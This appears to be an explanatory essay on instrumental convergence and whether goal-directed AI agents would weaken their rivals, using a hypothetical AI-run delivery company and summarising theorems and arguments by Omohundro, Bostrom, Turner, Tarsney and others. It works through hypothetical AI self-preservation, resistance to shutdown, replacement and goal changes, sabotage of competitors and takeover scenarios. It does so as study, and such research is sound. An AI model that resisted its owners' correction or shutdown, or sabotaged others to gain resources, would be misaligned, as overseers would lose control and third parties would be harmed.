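# How goal-directed AI systems might constrain their competitors: the instrumental argument and the evidence

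## Final goals, instrumental goals and rivals

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, because these help with nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave the definition that later writers usually quote. Both wrote mainly about what such systems might do to people, but the reasoning also applies to competitors. An AI system that draws on the same customers, electricity or computers as another agent may do better if that agent can do less, even if harming the agent is not one of the system's goals.

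A hypothetical city has two delivery companies, which charge their electric vans at the same public stations. One company is run by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and without a person approving each step. The agent sets prices, plans routes and signs contracts, and the company's owners score it on profit.

### What it means for a system to have a goal

The delivery agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions by their expected effect on an objective, here profit. In decision theory, the agent scores each possible action *a* by multiplying the probability of each outcome *o* by its value and adding the results, written Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). It takes the action with the highest total. The utility function U assigns each outcome a number for how well it meets the objective. Suppose renting a second depot has a 60 per cent chance of adding €10,000 a month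 to profit and a 40 per cent chance of reducing it by €5,000 a month. The expected gain is €6,000 minus €2,000, or €4,000 a month, so the agent rents the depot unless another use of the money has a higher expected gain.

No real system works through every outcome like this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a looser definition that fits machine learning better, under which a system plans towards goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent that Hafner and colleagues described in 2018. PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses a learned model of its environment to predict where each would lead, estimates the total reward along the way, and uses those estimates to refine the candidates. Many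 other systems consist of a single neural network with no separate part for prediction or evaluation. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far those systems plan in the same sense.

None of this requires AI systems to have an inner life. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) notes that readers can take his talk of an AI's goals, fears and reasons as metaphor. A system that can follow complex courses of action to maximise an objective will act as if it had such states, and that is enough to predict its behaviour.

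A system pursues a final goal for the goal's own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. The delivery agent's final goal is profit. Charged vans, cheap depots and loyal customers are instrumental goals, and the agent would give up any of them that stopped adding to profit. The owners presumably want the same profit for what they can do with it, so for them it is instrumental. Whether a goal is final or instrumental therefore depends on who is pursuing it.

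### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, can be combined with almost any final goal. A very capable system would therefore not come to value human welfare or fair competition merely by being capable.

That seems to leave little to predict. But drivers bound for a thousand different places nearly all stop for fuel, as *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, puts it, and an observer can forecast the stop without knowing the destination. (The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.)

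In his version, Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes self-improvement, protection of the utility function against modification, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play any more games if it is switched off, so letting someone switch it off scores very badly by its utility function. It therefore has a reason to protect itself even if nobody programs in an instinct for survival. On the website of Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro extends the same drives beyond machines to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria.

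Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that most adults file a tax return, which helps them achieve many other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He instead calls an instrumental goal convergent if, for many different final goals and in many situations, attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise them.

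The usual list has four entries:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do something for it later, provided that it still exists. It need place no value on survival as such.
- **Goal preservation**, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. If the delivery company's owners replaced the profit score with one for low emissions, the agent would earn less profit from then on. Judged by the goal it has now, the change is a loss. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, since an exact copy with the same goal can carry on the work.
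- **Cognitive improvement.** Better reasoning and better information usually lead to better decisions. They also cost something, and Bostrom's example of an organism that can do with less is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy, space and time, or the money that buys them, can serve almost any purpose. Even a modest goal may not set a limit. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check, and check again, that it really had made 32, as long as checking cost it nothing that it valued more.

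Bostrom adds better technology as a fifth instrumental goal, for much the same reasons as resources. But a technology that helps one agent can harm another. He gives the example of mechanised looms, which made textile production more efficient but made handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them.

Something can help with a goal and still not be worth pursuing, and Bostrom accepts that many agents will find this true of further resources or technology. He also denies that the thesis makes behaviour easy to predict. It concerns what an agent would seek, and a clever agent may seek it by means that no observer had thought of. Both authors argue from what it is to pursue a goal competently, using thought experiments as illustration, and neither paper tests whether trained systems behave this way.

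### What Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about other agents

Neither list includes weakening competitors as a separate goal. Other agents appear in both accounts indirectly, as owners of useful resources and as sources of danger.

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro said that having more resources helps with almost all goals, and that a system built only to pursue its goal has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Other agents threaten the system's own resources, and they can exploit inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel going round in circles, and an adversary who notices the loop can offer a series of bets that drain the person's money. Omohundro concludes that adversaries push agents towards consistency. He also describes a defence, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that changes the agent's goals.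 The agent adds to its utility function a term that values retaliation against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating sets back its other goals. If it can show others that the term is there, the threat becomes credible and may deter them.

Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) deals more directly with competition. He argues that a system has reason to acquire resources early, both because it can use them for longer and because the first mover can keep others from using them. He lists the means of getting resources that others already hold as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He puts trade first but does not work out there when a system would prefer it to the rest. The point about first movers matters more for rivalry because it describes a gain from shutting others out, in addition to the gain from using the resource.

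Bostrom describes an agent that values only calculating the digits of pi. In many situations, he writes, it would have a convergent instrumental reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". In a footnote, he adds that human beings might be such threats and are certainly made of physical resources.

His strongest claims about resources, however, concern what he calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition. He is much more careful about agents that compete with others of similar power. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort, and others may already have taken everything a latecomer could reach. He writes that uncertainty about whether other powerful agents exist complicates the instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The classic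 statement of the thesis is therefore least developed for agents that have rivals, and we cannot conclude from it alone that such an agent will attack them.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hesitant on their website. The danger they describe comes from indifference, not malice. A superintelligence would have reason to stop any developer, including its own, from building a second one, because the newcomer might force it to divide its resources or even destroy it. A group of superintelligences that had already agreed to share would have the same reason to keep out further members. If Anyone Builds It presents these steps as the result of imagining oneself in the system's position. This exercise can show that a strategy makes sense for an agent with very large ambitions, but not how often an agent with a smaller goal, such as running a delivery business, would do better by obstructing others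 than by getting on with its work.

### The delivery company and its rival

A rival is another agent or organisation whose activity can lower how far the system achieves its goal. In the imaginary city the other firm fits that description when it wins parcels that the agent's company would otherwise have carried. The agent could do at least four things about it:

- It could serve customers better, with lower prices or more punctual vans.
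- It could book up all the city's charging stations, including hours that its own vans do not need.
- It could offer the other firm cheap space in its depots, wait until that firm had closed its own, and from then on decide the terms.
- It could break into the other firm's dispatch software and disable it.

Any of these options may raise the agent's profit, but they affect the other firm differently. Better service may reduce the firm's revenue, but the firm remains free to improve its own service and win the customers back. Losing the charging stations, or depending on someone else's depots, would constrain the firm, meaning that it would continue to operate but could do less. Permanently disabling its software would eliminate it, which means ending either its existence or its activity in the contested area. The last three options all disempower the firm, which means they reduce its power,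 or ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. None of them requires ill will, and the agent would have no reason to choose any of them if the firm's activity didn't affect the agent's profit.

The agent might take such steps on its owners' behalf. They may have told it to put pressure on the other firm, or to make as much money as it could, without asking how it would do so.

The system might also be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. This can happen when its score leaves out something its designers care about. Ngo and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system rewarded for making money on the stock market, which might earn the most through illegal manipulation. Likewise, the delivery company's owners may want profit from honest trading, but if the score counts only profit, an outage at the other firm raises the score whatever caused the outage.

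An agent may learn the wrong goal even when it is trained on a good score. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents kept collecting keys very competently, although most were now useless. Similarly, if profit and market share always rose together while the delivery agent was in training, it could learn to pursue market share and continue even when doing so lost money.

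Wherever an agent's final goal came from, the agent has some instrumental reason to hold back a rival firm whose activity gets in the way of that goal. The goal's origin matters more for who would intervene. Owners who discover that their agent has been chasing market share at a loss will want to correct it. But owners who told their agent to maximise profit may see nothing to correct while profits are rising, which leaves the rival firm, a court or a regulator to object.

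## When a rival becomes an obstacle to a goal

An agent can have some reason to hold back a rival and still have better reasons to leave it alone. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that arguments from instrumental convergence often skip this point, and that some of his own earlier work left it vague. Seeking power is rational for an AI system only if it is better than every other option the system has, given everything the system values. Showing that power would help with part of what the system pursues is not enough.

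### The argument in five premises

Applied to a system with a rival, the full argument is:

1. The system chooses actions by their expected effect on its goal.
2. The rival's activity lowers the result that the system can expect.
3. The system has options that reduce what the rival can do.
4. At least one of those options gains more than it costs, counting retaliation and penalties.
5. Nothing in the system's goals or limits rules that option out.

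So the system takes the option with the highest net value, which need not be the most destructive one.

Suppose the delivery agent expects a profit of €100,000 next month if it changes nothing, and considers three changes. Better maintenance would make its vans more punctual. Booking up the charging stations would cost €5,000 for hours its vans don't need and carry a 10 per cent chance of a €30,000 fine. Breaking into the other firm's dispatch software would carry a 40 per cent chance of €200,000 in damages.

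| Option | Gain in profit | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More punctual vans | €13,000 | €6,000 | €7,000 |
| Booking up the charging stations | €12,000 | €8,000 | €4,000 |
| Disabling the rival's software | €30,000 | €80,000 | −€50,000 |

If the agent can make only one change, it fixes its own vans rather than booking the charging stations, even though all five premises hold for the stations. If it can do both and the gains add up, it does both and nets €11,000. Fair competition replaces obstruction only when the two need the same money, staff or time.

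The break-in ranks last in the table because of the damages. An agent certain that nobody would trace the attack would rank it first. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes the similar point that wiping out humanity might be the most efficient way to prevent human opposition, much as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. That comparison leaves out possible retaliation, which determines where the break-in ranks in the delivery example.

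Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, one that seeks power in ways nobody intended, with its best alternative. He illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live under a false identity abroad. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. The same considerations apply to the delivery agent, except that obstructing the other firm need not be rogue, since the agent's owners may welcome it.

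Critics doubt premise 1, that the system chooses by expected effect. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts a strict form of it, expected-utility maximisation, and concedes that this is a substantive assumption, though it leaves the agent's final goals open. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) lists the elimination of obstacles among the supposed convergent goals and objects to the whole picture of an agent with one overriding goal. Intelligent agents make compromises and sometimes choose at random. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, adapt so readily to context that their answers to different prompts can seem to imply inconsistent values.

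However, the five premises don't require a system to keep one goal for life. Carlsmith requires only that planning drives the behaviour in question and that the system stays consistent long enough to carry out its plan. An agent that books every charger on Monday and cancels on Tuesday does little to constrain anyone. Inconsistency therefore casts more doubt on schemes that take months than on a booking that takes a minute.

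### Measuring the obstacle

A rival is an obstacle to the extent that the agent could expect a better result if the rival could do less. For a particular constraint *c*, such as "no charging before 8 p.m.", the size of the obstacle is a difference:

Δ(*c*) = V(*c*) − V(0)

V(*c*) is the best result the agent can expect with the constraint in place, and V(0) is the best without it. If the difference, Δ(*c*), is positive, the rival is an obstacle with respect to that constraint. In the charging-station example, Δ(*c*) is €112,000 minus €100,000, or €12,000, before subtracting the cost of imposing the constraint, which premise 4 covers. Both values assume that the agent does as well as it can in each case, so Δ(*c*) would be smaller if the agent's own vans could charge cheaply somewhere else.

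*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version of this comparison. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could attain higher expected utility by setting X as well as making its usual decision. In symbols, max E[U] over the agent's policies π is less than the maximum over both π and a new rule *g* for setting X. A rival is an obstacle in the special case where the setting of X that helps the agent leaves the rival able to do less. Value of control can also be positive because the agent would gain from a stronger rival.

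An agent may be unable to control something it would benefit from controlling. Rain slows the vans, so the delivery agent would profit from controlling the weather, but it can't. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent's decision can change its expected utility through its effect on a variable X. In their diagram of the situation, arrows run from causes to effects, and the incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to utility. For the delivery agent, such a path leads from its bookings to the other firm's charging hours, then to the number of parcels that firm can carry, and finally to the agent's profit.

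The paper's own example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change them. The diagram shows the same path whether the city has one contested charger or 500, so it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. We still need estimates like those in the table to tell whether obstruction would be worthwhile.

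### Scarce resources, interference and replacement

The difference can arise because the rival uses a scarce resource. If the charging stations stand empty for half the day, the other firm's charging doesn't affect the agent's deliveries and Δ is zero. Once vans have to queue, every hour the other firm uses can delay one of the agent's parcels. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an extreme case that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined, in which an AI turns the entire planet into computing resources to maximise its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Letting people use any of those resources for something else would lower that chance, perhaps only slightly, but an AI that values only the proof would have no reason to accept that.

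A rival that uses nothing the agent needs may still be able to block or undo what the agent does. Suppose the agent plans a new depot that would add €40,000 to profit and requires three permits, and a rival firm has a 20 per cent chance of blocking each one, independently. The chance of getting all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If nothing else could go wrong, taking away the firm's ability to object would be worth about €19,500 to the agent, even if the firm had not yet objected to anything. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would prefer plans that leave few or no relevant decisions to other agents, because such plans are more likely to succeed.

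Finally, the rival may be able to replace, alter or shut down the system. The other firm might buy the delivery company and switch off its agent. Omohundro argues that if his chess robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. He argues that it would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers in addition to chess.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't depend on how many possible goals favour survival. If a goal requires the system to run for some period, shutting it down before that period ends means, by definition, that the goal is less fully achieved.

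Some goals don't require a particular system to achieve them. Suppose a company's owners consider replacing their agent with a better one sold by another firm. If the agent's goal is for the company to profit, whichever system earns the profit, it has reason to help with the handover. But if its goal is to earn the profit itself, being replaced would prevent it from achieving that goal, so the seller is an obstacle. The two goals could produce the same behaviour until the owners started looking for a replacement.

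### How the form of the goal changes the answer

Premise 2, that the rival's activity lowers the expected result, can be true for one goal and false for another in the same market. Suppose the agent's company carries 6,000 parcels a day and its rival carries 4,000, and some constraint would reduce the rival's volume by 1,000 parcels a day.

If the goal is market share, the constraint helps even when nobody else picks up the parcels the rival stops carrying. The company's share rises from 60 per cent to about 67 per cent, because it now carries 6,000 parcels out of 9,000, though it has gained no customers or income. With a relative goal like this, any loss for the rival is a gain for the agent. If the goal is to finish the year in first place, the chance of winning is what matters, so a rival close behind is a bigger obstacle than one with no hope of catching up.

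Economists have studied this incentive in people. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as "a deliberate and costly act of damaging a rival's likelihood of winning", and finds it in sports, war, promotion tournaments and political campaigns. *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2005) notes that pay based on relative performance may tempt workers to degrade their competitors' output. In the laboratory experiment in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a wider gap between the prizes increased both effort and sabotage. Communication could curb the sabotage when the participants agreed on flat prizes and higher output. These results are about people, but they bear on how owners should score an agent. Rewarding it for beating the other firm gives it a reason to do damage that a reward for profit might not.

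Profit is an absolute goal, so a rival's losses matter to the agent only if they increase its own company's profit. If 600 of the rival's 1,000 lost parcels come to the agent's company at a margin of €2 each, the constraint is worth €1,200 a day, but it is worth nothing if all 1,000 customers give up on sending parcels. A rival therefore doesn't reduce the agent's profit by serving customers the agent could never reach, although it does reduce the agent's market share. Profit is also open-ended. Because it has no upper limit, a rival that competes for the same customers remains an obstacle however rich the company becomes. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on open-ended goals like this when it argues that a superintelligence would prefer not to share resources.

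A bounded goal, such as "deliver these 500 parcels by Friday", can be fully achieved. If the agent already has a 99.5 per cent chance of success, constraining a rival firm can add at most half a percentage point. But if a shortage of chargers has cut that chance to 60 per cent, the possible gain is 40 points, and a rival using the last chargers may be a serious obstacle.

So bounding a goal limits this gain without removing it. Minsky's AI has only one conjecture to prove, and Bostrom's paperclip maker has 32 paperclips to make, yet both could use more resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes the related point that unintended preferences which take little to satisfy aren't dangerous in themselves, but become dangerous if the best way to satisfy them is to get around the developers' control. An agent with 500 parcels to deliver will usually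 do better by loading the vans than by hindering a rival.

Premise 2 can fail altogether when the rival shares the goal. Suppose both firms' agents aim to get medicines to every hospital in the city, whoever carries them. The other firm's deliveries then help achieve the goal, so constraining that firm would normally make the result worse. Two agents that each maximise their own company's profit don't share a goal in this sense, even if their instructions are identical. Agents that do share a goal may still compete for resources. If the other firm charges half-loaded vans while fully loaded ones wait, the agent could improve deliveries by taking over some of that firm's charging slots.

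### Time horizon and aversion to harm

Some ways of weakening a rival take too long to be useful. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to hack into other machines and use it. He thinks many useful tasks are too short to give an AI much reason to seek power on a large scale. A longer task, such as helping a company grow over five years, would leave more time to gain power and use it.

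Luring the other firm into cheap depot space and then raising the rent is a slow scheme of this kind. Suppose the discount costs €8,000 a month for six months and the higher rent then brings in €10,000 a month. An agent that counts only the first six months sees a loss of €48,000 and doesn't try it. But the scheme breaks even in the eleventh month and earns a net €132,000 over two years.

A short horizon can also make an agent less cautious. Under premise 4, a penalty matters only if it affects the agent's goal. An agent whose only goal is to deliver 500 parcels this Friday would ignore a fine due the following March, though the same fine might deter an agent with a five-year profit target.

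An agent may also have a built-in aversion to harming others. Omohundro's chess robot has none, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder, so premise 5 holds by construction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can't assume the same of AI agents in general. An agent may not pursue something that would help with one of its goals, because it has other goals too. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument that AI systems will resist shutdown. One way to fill the gap is to assume that these systems place no final value on things like human welfare, or that their other goals can often outweigh that value.

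Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against the view that an AI would take every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent with a budget, a profit target and a competitor would act, because the model only had to answer a question.

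An agent can weigh its aversion to harming a rival against what it would gain. Suppose the delivery agent treats every euro the other firm loses as a loss of 50 cents to itself. If booking up the charging stations would bring the agent a net gain of €4,000 but cost the other firm €15,000, the agent subtracts €7,500 from its gain and drops the plan. It would go ahead if its net gain were €20,000.

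Aversion can also work as a ban, so that the agent rejects a break-in however much it would gain. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that motivations of this kind, which apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes, matter most for safety. But the ban has to cover the right actions, because an agent that refuses to break into computers may still book every charger in the city. The name of an action can also affect behavior, at least in people. Participants in *Sabotage in Tournaments* did less damage when the experimenters explicitly called it "sabotage".

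### Suppliers, successors and firms in the way

Suppose the other firm also carries some of the agent's parcels to the outer suburbs, more cheaply than the agent could. Cutting the firm's charging hours across the city would win the agent €12,000 worth of business but add €15,000 to its suburban costs. The agent would be €3,000 worse off, so the firm isn't an obstacle with respect to that constraint. Blocking only the chargers in the city centre might win the same business and leave the suburban service intact. Whether a supplier is an obstacle therefore depends on the constraint being considered.

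The firm is protected only while it remains useful to the delivery agent. Bostrom warns that an agent which cooperates for instrumental reasons would change its behaviour as soon as it expected to do better by other means. His pi-calculating agent would destroy humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way. Opening its own suburban depot could be enough to make the delivery agent stop cooperating with the firm.

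A rival may also be keeping out a more damaging competitor. Suppose that driving the other firm out of business would raise the agent's monthly profit from €100,000 to €125,000, unless a national chain moved in, in which case profit would fall to €70,000. If the chance of that is 60 per cent, the expected profit is €92,000, and the agent is better off with its present competitor. This is true whenever the chance is above about 45 per cent. The agent could still gain from a milder constraint that left the firm in business and did not attract the chain.

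A firm can also be an obstacle only because it holds something the agent could use. For example, its depot might occupy the only plot beside the motorway where the agent could build. The agent would gain if the firm had to leave, so the definition counts the firm as an obstacle with respect to that plot. But the gain comes from the land, and would be just as large if the firm moved to an equally good site and kept all its customers. The agent might solve the problem without weakening the firm by buying the plot at a generous price. Buying the plot wouldn't help if the agent's gain depended on the firm carrying fewer parcels.

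An agent can also harm a firm that isn't an obstacle. Its extra vans on the ring road might slow the other firm's deliveries without bringing the agent any customers. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects like this from their definition of an instrumental control incentive, because the slowdown adds nothing to the agent's utility. One test is whether the agent would have sent the same vans if the other firm had its own road. If it would, the slowdown is a side effect, and the agent has no reason to refuse an equally fast route that avoids it.

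## Whether weakening others is useful for almost any goal

The delivery agent's reasons for holding back the other firm came from a goal that its owners chose and could write down. Instrumental convergence is a bolder claim because it covers systems whose goals nobody knows. If weakening competitors helped with nearly every goal, we could expect an AI agent to try it even if we knew nothing about its goal. Several researchers have tried to formalize the claim mathematically. Most of what they proved concerns an agent gaining resources and options for itself, and showing that it would also take them away from others requires extra assumptions.

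### Resources in places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the universe as a set of separate regions. The agent acts in all the regions at once, and its actions change each region's state. Some actions need resources, which the agent must divide among the regions, and some produce more. Resources are anything that makes further actions possible, including technology as well as energy and matter. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the feasible plan with the highest total value.

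An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same value to it. The paper's three theorems explain why such an agent often wouldn't leave the region alone. They rely on what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a plan that borrows resources, gives them all back and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them.

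Suppose the agent's best plan does nothing productive in the region but leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch there. Adding the cheap lunch would leave the agent no worse off, so at least one equally good plan includes it. This first theorem shows only that interference is hard to rule out. The second theorem shows that every optimal plan interferes with the region by drawing on its resources, if those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them.

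The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Let *u* be the best total the agent can get from the other regions without the extra resources, and *w* the total it can get there with them. Let *d* be the most that the region's own state can matter to the agent. Every optimal plan draws on the region if

*w* > *u* + *d*

Suppose the other delivery firm's yard is such a region, and the agent would count any disturbance there as a loss of at most €3,000. If using the chargers in the yard would add €12,000 to the agent's profit elsewhere, every optimal plan uses them. This much concern for the rival could protect the yard only if the agent would gain €3,000 or less from using it. If the agent counted the disturbance as a loss of up to €15,000, the theorem would no longer apply.

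Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. If the agent places no value on a region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it will burn all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it values the region, it still leaves at most one 0 there, because it would burn one 0 for the energy to turn another into a 1. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked its original pattern would lose out.

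The paper uses the model to answer two arguments for optimism. The first is that resources are so plentiful that a powerful AI would have no reason to compete with people for theirs. But plentiful energy in the asteroid belt doesn't make energy on Earth worthless. To conclude that the AI would leave Earth alone, we would have to show that taking Earth's resources would use up more than it brought in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The second argument is that trade is useful for most goals, so intelligent systems will cooperate. In the model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking the resources by force. Expecting cooperation is therefore reasonable if the agent is no stronger than its trading partners, but not if it is much stronger.

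This model represents other agents only as part of how a region behaves. The agent must already be able to predict what will happen when it acts there, including whether anyone will fight back, so the modeller has to assume how hard it is to seize resources. Any loss to the occupants is a by-product of the agent taking those resources. The theorems support the argument when a firm occupies land that the agent could use, but they don't show that the agent gains from the firm being able to do less, which is the case that matters most for rivalry.

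### Counting the goals that favour more options

Some critics say that people who fear power-seeking AI are attributing human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds with theorems that make no reference to instincts. The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Each state carries a reward, and the agent's action in that state determines the probability of each next state. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

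Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it with a quantity that they write in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R is a reward function representing a possible goal, and V\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with that goal can collect starting from state *s*. R(*s*) is subtracted because the agent can no longer influence the reward for the starting state. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total over time into an average per step.

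Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. An agent stuck forever in a state with reward *r* collects 10*r*. Subtracting the first *r* leaves 9*r*, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives *r*, which averages 1/2. So a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With *n* states to choose from, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each further option raises it, but by less than the one before.

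The main theorems concern which actions are optimal for most goals. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options in the larger part include a copy of everything in the smaller part, with the states renamed. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They prove that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger part as favour the smaller one. The proof pairs each version that favours the smaller part with one that favours the larger part, by swapping the rewards between the smaller part and its copy.

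Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of three. If the four states have different rewards, the best state is on the right in three-quarters of the possible ways to assign those rewards. In those cases, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward would go right.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on keeps many other states within reach. So for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown if it can. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards in place of the usual score. For most such rewards, the agent still does better if it doesn't run into a ghost straight away, because death leads only to the "game over" screen, while survival leads to thousands of other possible endings.

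More POWER isn't always better, though. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can go to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3. Going to the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. An agent that already knows which state it wants to reach may have little use for extra options.

Turner and colleagues proved these results for agents that act optimally and can see the whole state of a finite environment, and they note that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to many other ways of making decisions. It also finds that a larger share of a system's possible settings lead it to seek power when more power is at stake.

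*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* discusses other agents only at the end. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of anyone else in the environment. But they also write that "we do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Their theorems don't prove that AI systems would fight their competitors, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

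### Power as the set of lotteries within reach

Tarsney drops the assumption that goals consist of rewards collected over time. In his framework, the agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and the agent's power depends on the set of lotteries it can choose from. He represents ignorance about the agent's goal with a random utility function. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

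In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more. If someone lends the delivery agent a depot free of charge and lets it leave the depot empty, the agent can still do everything it could before. A random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, because it can never do worse there and may do better. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and would even take a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, since they improve an agent's chances whatever it is trying to do.

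Few real choices are so clear-cut. Paying rent for a depot, for example, rules out the outcomes in which the company keeps the money. Tarsney therefore also compares positions that offer different outcomes. In one of his examples, the first position lets the agent choose between two outcomes, and the second gives it a coin flip between two others. The first position gives the agent more control, and a random agent is more likely to choose it. But an agent that prefers both of the coin-flip outcomes to the other two will take the coin flip.

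Tarsney then proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every pair and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares two positions:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/6.

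An agent that would be satisfied with every outcome except one is certain to be satisfied in the first position and has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Which position is better therefore depends on how many outcomes would satisfy the agent, and we can't tell that if we know nothing about its goal.

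Which way of weakening a rival is most useful also depends on the agent's goal. Suppose the delivery agent could either stop the other firm from ever buying its company or take that firm's charging slots. An agent that only wants its company to survive would care more about preventing the purchase, while one that wants to become the largest carrier in the country might prefer the charging slots. Even if we knew that both agents would seek power, we couldn't tell which constraint either would impose without knowing what it wanted the power for.

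The prediction is strongest when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position offers more expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it, unless it could expect to do very well anyway. Tarsney thinks convergence may tell us relatively little about what agents will do in a world where many hold power and none can hope to dominate. An agent still competing with rivals of similar strength is in such a world.

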